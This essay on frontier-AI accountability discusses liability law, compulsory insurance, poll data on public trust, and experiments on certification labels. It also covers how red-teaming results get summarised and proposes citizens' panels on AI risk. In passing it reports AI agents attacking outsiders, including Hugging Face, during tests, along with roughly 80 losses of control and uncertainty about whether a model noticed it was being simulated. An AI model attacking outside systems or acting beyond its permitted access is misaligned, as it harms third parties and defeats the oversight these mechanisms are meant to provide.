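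Directors also have to consider lawsuits from people their products harm. Negligence law makes a company pay if it failed to take reasonable care and someone was harmed as a result. Strict liability for a defective product doesn't require proof of carelessness. Florida made both kinds of claim in June 2026, when it sued OpenAI and Altman over harm it attributes to ChatGPT. PPC Land (2026) counts ten claims, including public nuisance, and reports that the state wants damages and penalties of up to $10,000 per violation. *Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI and CEO Altman* (The Decoder) describes the nuisance theory as unusual and a possible precedent. Florida also wants Altman held personally liable, which would give a chief executive a reason to take care that a fine on the company doesn't.

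FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson has suggested that developers should be liable when agents they instruct in cybersecurity tests end up hacking someone. Under such a rule, the victim would not have to prove what the developer should have done differently, which is hard when the developer holds the records.

Liability is weakest for the largest disasters, because a company can't pay more than it has. Suppose a developer runs a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing $100 billion of damage. The expected damage is $100 million a year. If the company would go bankrupt after paying $30 billion, its owners' expected loss is only $30 million a year. The owners would therefore lose money by spending $50 million a year on a safeguard that removed the risk, even though it would prevent twice that much expected damage.

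Compulsory insurance could close that gap. If the developer had to insure the full $100 billion, a fair premium would be at least $100 million a year. Spending $50 million on the safeguard would then be worthwhile, provided the insurer stopped charging for the risk it removed. The insurer would also lose money if it overlooked a danger, so it would have a stronger reason to examine the company closely than an auditor who wants to be hired again.

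Insurance can encourage safety only if insurers can tell a safe developer from a dangerous one. Car insurers can learn from millions of past accidents, but AI insurers have no record of catastrophes and would have to rely on the same unsettled measurements as auditors. They might charge every developer the same premium, which would give none of them a reason to improve, or refuse to cover catastrophes at all. The United States faced a similar problem with nuclear power. It requires reactor operators to buy private insurance and to share the cost of a larger accident, but it also caps their total liability. A shared fund would give AI developers a reason to watch each other's safety, although a cap would leave the public to bear any losses above it.

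## Whether these mechanisms earn public trust

Like insurers, the public needs to tell safe developers from dangerous ones, and trusting them all more would not help. In *What makes a Good Auditor?*, a 2009 lecture, the philosopher Onora O'Neill distinguished trust, which people give or refuse, from trustworthiness, which depends on the honesty, competence and reliability of the person or institution they are judging. O'Neill thinks trust is worth having only when it goes to those who deserve it, so an audit that encourages trust in the untrustworthy is worse than useless. In *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, a TEDx talk, she calls the aim of increasing trust misconceived.

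People also usually need to decide whether to believe a particular claim or rely on a particular promise, rather than judge a whole institution. Someone could sensibly trust a developer to guard its model weights and still doubt what it says about how likely it is to lose control of a model.

| | People trust the developer | People don't trust the developer |
|---|---|---|
| **Safe developer** | They benefit from its products, and its care pays off | They miss the benefits, and its care goes unrewarded |
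| **Unsafe developer** | They rely on products that may harm them or others | They avoid the harm, and lost sales press it to improve |

Suppose eight safe developers and two unsafe ones carry the same safety label, and the label brings each of them 100 new customers. Each new customer gains $1,000 on average from a safe developer or loses $10,000 from an unsafe one. The safe developers' new customers gain $800,000 in total and the unsafe developers' lose $2 million, so the label does net harm even though most of the developers carrying it are safe. Even if the losses were small enough to make the total positive, the label would give developers no reason to be safe, because it brings unsafe developers as many customers as safe ones. A better mechanism would move customers from unsafe developers to safe ones, which might not change the overall level of trust.

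### What people tell pollsters

Most of the recent polls on this subject come from the United States. Gallup (2025) asked about trust in businesses that use AI, and Gallup (2026) asked about confidence in large technology companies. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) gives the wording of two questions whose results The Next Web (2026) reported. Vigers and Lall describe another Gallup poll in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, which the advocacy group Public Citizen dates to September 2025. Verasight, a polling company, reports its own survey in *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026).

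| Poll | Who answered | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, May 2025 | 3,007 US adults | How much they trust businesses to use AI responsibly | 3% a lot, 28% some, 41% not much, 28% not at all |
| Vigers and Lall, September 2025 | US adults, nationally representative | Who should test AI systems for safety before release | 72% independent experts, 48% the government, 37% each company |
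| Pew Research Center, February 2026 | US adults | Confidence in US companies "to develop and use AI responsibly" | 59% little or none |
| Pew Research Center, February 2026 | US adults | Confidence in the US government "to regulate use of AI effectively" | 67% little or none |
| Gallup, June 2026 | US adults | Confidence in "large technology companies" | 20% a great deal or quite a lot, 38% some, 39% very little, 2% none |
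| Verasight, June 2026 | 1,690 US adults | Whether to make AI companies publish safety tests of their most powerful systems | 89% support, 11% oppose |
| Verasight, June 2026 | 1,690 US adults | "who do you trust more to determine whether the model is safe?" | 30% the US government, 14% Anthropic, 56% not familiar enough to say |

Some of these figures depend heavily on how the pollster groups the answers. Gallup's headline that 31% of Americans trust businesses on AI includes the 28% who answered "some". In its June 2026 poll, Gallup's headline figure for technology companies was 20%, which left out people who answered "some". Including them would have raised it to 58%.

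Poll results also depend on the answers offered. Verasight's results on publishing safety tests show only degrees of support and opposition, with no "don't know". When Verasight asked whom people trusted to judge a model and let them avoid choosing, more than half did so. The 89% support for publishing safety tests is good evidence that people like the idea of disclosure, but many of them might struggle to say what a company should disclose. Independent review of the most powerful systems before deployment also had 89% support.

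The government does worse than companies in Pew's poll and better than Anthropic in Verasight's. Both results could be right, because Pew asked about companies and the government separately, while Verasight made people choose between them. Someone who expects the government to regulate badly may still prefer it to a company judging its own model. When the government and companies disagree about safety, 49% of Verasight's respondents wanted the government to have the final say and 16% wanted the companies to have it. Opinions of the government probably also depend on who is running it, since Pew found that Democrats had become more sceptical than Republicans of its ability to regulate AI.

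Independent experts do best, but the results don't show whether people would still consider an expert independent if the developer chose and paid them, as state laws allow. All the polls in the table predate OpenAI's disclosure in July 2026 that its agents had attacked Hugging Face.

Americans' trust in businesses on AI rose from 21% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, but Gallup (2026) found that their attitudes to AI had since cooled, especially among young adults. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* found that people's trust in their own governments to regulate AI is highest in Southeast Asia, while North Americans and Europeans are more sceptical.

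### Labels and test results in experiments

Polls record what people think of companies in general, while experiments can test whether a particular piece of evidence changes their minds. The experiments below used loan decisions, investment advice and hotel reviews, not frontier developers, so they are only indirect evidence of how system cards or audits of OpenAI affect public trust.

*Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (Scharowski, Benk and colleagues, 2023) reports the most encouraging result for labels. In the study, 302 Swiss adults each picked a low-stakes AI system, such as a route planner, and a high-stakes one, such as a tool for medical diagnosis, and rated their trust in both from 0 to 100. They then learned about a real Swiss label, which independent auditors award for security, data protection, reliability and fair treatment of users, and rated the same systems with the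 label. Average trust rose from 49.4 to 58.5 for the high-stakes systems and from 66.7 to 73.3 for the low-stakes ones, which are small to medium effects.

The study had no control group, and the same people gave both ratings, just before and just after reading about the label. Some may have raised their scores because the researchers obviously expected them to. The label did not certify a system's accuracy, and some interviewees warned that a label without accuracy figures could lead to "blind trust". Only 2 of the 12 interviewees understood "fair user interaction" as the label's designers meant it.

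Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) object in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* that researchers often measure trust with general ratings unconnected to how well a system performs. A nine-point rise in trust would be welcome if a diagnostic tool worked well but dangerous if it didn't, and Scharowski's participants had no way to tell which kind they were rating.

In *Formal verification for robo-advisors*, Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025) tested whether people respond more to stronger assurance. They told 520 people in Germany to imagine investing a €100,000 inheritance and randomly assigned each one of four advisers. Three were AI systems. One had no assurance, one had a certificate from TÜV (a German testing organisation best known for inspecting cars), and one had a mathematical proof that it would follow the client's preferences. Such a proof is much stronger evidence than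 a certificate about the company's procedures. The fourth adviser was human.

| AI adviser | Average trust (1 to 5) | Average investment | Median investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assurance | 3.16 | €51,673 | €50,000 |
| Certified | 3.06 | €54,454 | €50,000 |
| Mathematically verified | 3.04 | €56,020 | €65,000 |

None of these differences was statistically significant, and the type of assurance explained only 0.3% of the variation in trust. The study's sample was sized to detect an effect of about 2%, so it could have missed a smaller one. People felt they understood the verified adviser better than the one with no assurance, but this did not make them trust it more. Their trust changed substantially when they later learned whether the investment had made or lost money.

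People may care more about who issued a label than about what the issuer checked. *In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024) found that AI trust seals generally had no effect, although trust rose among people who trusted the issuing institution. Participants most wanted verification, which was also what they understood least. In interviews for *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025), labels from an unbiased outside body were the most popular, and people had mixed feelings about companies certifying themselves.

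These results are discouraging for the plan to tell the public how thorough an audit was by publishing its AI Assurance Level. If people invested about as much with a proof as with a certificate, few will react differently to AAL-1 and AAL-3. The levels could still help insurers or large customers, who can employ someone to learn what they mean. Most other people will have to rely on the auditor's reputation. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends publishing assessments of auditors and creating an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw their accreditation. These measures would at least give that reputation some basis.

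Specific facts about performance may work better than labels. Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026), in *When Life Gives You AI*, built a simulated market in which people could make each decision themselves or hand it to any of ten AI systems, some of them poor. One task was to spot fake hotel reviews. Without information about quality, people used AI too little when few systems were poor and too much when many were. When shown each system's accuracy, they became much better at avoiding the poor ones, although this helped less when poor systems dominated the market. They did not delegate more decisions overall, so their trust was better placed but no greater, which is the result O'Neill wants.

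Further disclosure had limited benefits. In the market where poor systems were most common, some participants also saw how good each system's data was, which indicated how well it would cope with new cases. They avoided the poor systems, but still handed over only about 58% of their decisions to systems that were right 90% of the time. This left them about 20% worse off than if they had delegated everything. The researchers suggest that risk aversion may be one reason.

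Frontier developers can't easily copy this design. The experimenters supplied true scores on a common scale for tasks with right answers, but no such score exists for the chance that a model will help someone build a weapon.

### How a test report reaches the public

Few people read red-teaming reports. Most learn about them from summaries, and each round of summarizing can leave out the conditions needed to interpret a result.

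In AISI's supply-chain test of GPT-6 Astra, the result depended heavily on how explicitly AISI ruled out internet access. A journalist with room for one number could truthfully write that Astra attacked outsiders in 12% of tests, or in 0.4%, but either figure alone would mislead readers. AISI was also unsure whether the model had noticed the simulation, and explaining that would take another paragraph, which an editor might well cut.

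The meaning of a number can also change as people repeat it. California's attorney general, for example, described OpenAI's 80 or so losses of control as cyber incidents. Academics and specialist bloggers preserve more of the detail, but they reach a much smaller audience.

Business customers often need a yes-or-no answer. Suppose a hospital's purchasing form has a box to tick if an independent body has tested the model. A developer that gave testers three months and one that gave them three days can both tick it. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that governments write audit requirements into their purchasing rules, with the strictest for areas such as health and defence. If the form required a minimum assurance level and the date of the audit, the hospital could tell the two developers apart without reading the report.

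Legislators can question a company, but they often start from what reporters have noticed, as House Democrats did in their October letter to Sam Altman. They may never learn of a fault in the middle of a long system card.

O'Neill explains why it is hard to avoid shortening institutional reports. The full reports are often too dense for the public, while simple ratings are readable only because they hide questionable assumptions. A school league table, for instance, treats a top mark in one subject as equal to a top mark in another. The letter grades that some indices give AI companies combine just as many different things.

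She also points out that a long document can protect its writer even if readers learn little from it. A patient who signs a consent form they can't understand may learn nothing about the operation, but the signature still protects the doctor from liability. A system card could work the same way if a company can later show that it disclosed a fault, even though hardly any users knew about it. One partial remedy would be to let the outside testers write a page at the front of the card describing their worst finding, the conditions in which it occurred and what they did not have time to test. Journalists would then start from the testers' summary instead of the company's.

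### Candour and false comfort

Companies might reasonably fear being punished for honesty on such a page, and some evidence supports this fear. In an experiment described in *To Err Is AI!* (2024), people examined an AI system's mistakes in an exercise meant to help them judge when to rely on it. Those who saw its weaknesses early underestimated its performance and relied on it less. Their underestimation is also misplaced mistrust, which can cause harm. O'Neill gives the example of parents who refused the MMR vaccine and exposed children to measles.

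Erlei and colleagues recount an argument from economics that developers should still benefit from honesty. Suppose three developers have models that fail a safety test 1%, 5% and 20% of the time, and none of them publishes its result. Customers who know only the average assume a failure rate of about 9% for each. The best developer gains by publishing its 1%. Customers then expect an average of 12.5% from the other two, so the middle one gains by publishing its 5%. Customers can then infer that the last developer's model fails 20% of the time, even if it publishes nothing.

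The argument for voluntary disclosure depends on customers noticing when a developer doesn't disclose something and on all developers using the same test. Frontier developers run different tests and can decline to run one. Sellers in other markets also disclose selectively or make bad news hard to find. Compulsory disclosure has had some success. Requiring restaurants to display hygiene grades prominently led them to improve and drew diners to the cleaner ones. But compulsory report cards for American healthcare providers encouraged them to select their patients to protect their scores. An AI developer could similarly choose an easy test, unless a regulator or an outside evaluator chose the test.

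Reassuring reports could also make people too confident. Tausch and colleagues describe a study from the early days of online shopping, in which customers expected better products from a website with a seal, although the seal vouched only for the site's business and security practices. Customers could just as easily take "independently audited" to mean "safe". Readers could make the same mistake with a clean red-teaming result, because they may not know how little a few hundred failed attacks can prove.

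False comfort is the more serious of the two problems. A law that makes every large developer publish the same kinds of results can greatly reduce the penalty for candour, because an honest company no longer stands out, but it would not stop developers from all publishing equally empty reassurance. If a candid report scares off too many customers, those customers miss out on a good product and the developer loses sales, whereas if a reassuring report is wrong about a dangerous model, people who never used the model or read the report may be hurt.

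A fall in public trust need not count against a mechanism. O'Neill observed that polls had generally shown declining trust over the decades in which governments made institutions more accountable. She blamed part of this on real malpractice and part on systems that produce evidence ordinary people can't use. The polls don't show how much each contributed. If people trusted OpenAI less after reading METR's account of the Hugging Face attack, the investigation may have worked as intended.

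### A public say over risk

So far the public has appeared only as an audience. But some decisions about AI risk are not technical. Although specialists can estimate how likely a model is to cause a disaster, they have no special authority to decide how much of that risk everyone else should bear.

Polls are a poor way to decide how much to slow AI development for the sake of safety. Vigers and Lall report that 80% of Americans want the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI develops more slowly, and only 9% would put speed first. The pollsters did not tell respondents how much slower development would be or how much safer AI would become, and someone who would accept a month's delay might not accept five years. They also did not explore which rules respondents had in mind.

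Even a carefully designed survey finds some unsettled preferences. For *The Constitutional Coverage Trilemma in AI Governance* (2026), researchers asked US adults to choose between values that an AI model might have to trade off, such as safety and honesty. They presented each of ten choices twice, with the order reversed. The 1,649 people in the final sample gave the same answer both times in about 79% of cases. They took nine seconds longer on the choices where they switched, which the researchers interpret as a sign of indifference rather than carelessness.

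A citizens' panel would give people time to form a view. A public body could choose a few dozen or a few hundred people by lottery, pay them to spend several weekends questioning developers and critics, and ask them which dangers to test for and how much risk to accept. The closest a frontier developer has come is a more modest experiment in 2023. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot, and Anthropic trained an experimental model on the result. About half of the public's rules matched ideas in the company's own rules. The experiment showed that a developer can turn public preferences into training instructions, but it did not give anyone outside the company a say over danger thresholds or releases.

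A panel would be especially useful for deciding what to test. Ordinary people may care about emotional dependence on chatbots, which the state laws leave out, at least as much as about rarer disasters, and they can say so without technical expertise. They could also say what an ambiguous threshold should mean. When METR disagreed with Anthropic about automated research, Anthropic answered that question itself.

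Setting a number would be harder, because few people have a feel for the difference between a yearly risk of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000. A panel's answer could depend on which experts it heard and how they framed the choice. Whoever picked the experts would have considerable influence, so the developers should not pick them. The panel would also need a legal connection to a body with power over developers, because a company could ignore a panel that only advised it. The law could at least require a regulator to adopt the panel's recommendations or publish its reasons for refusing.
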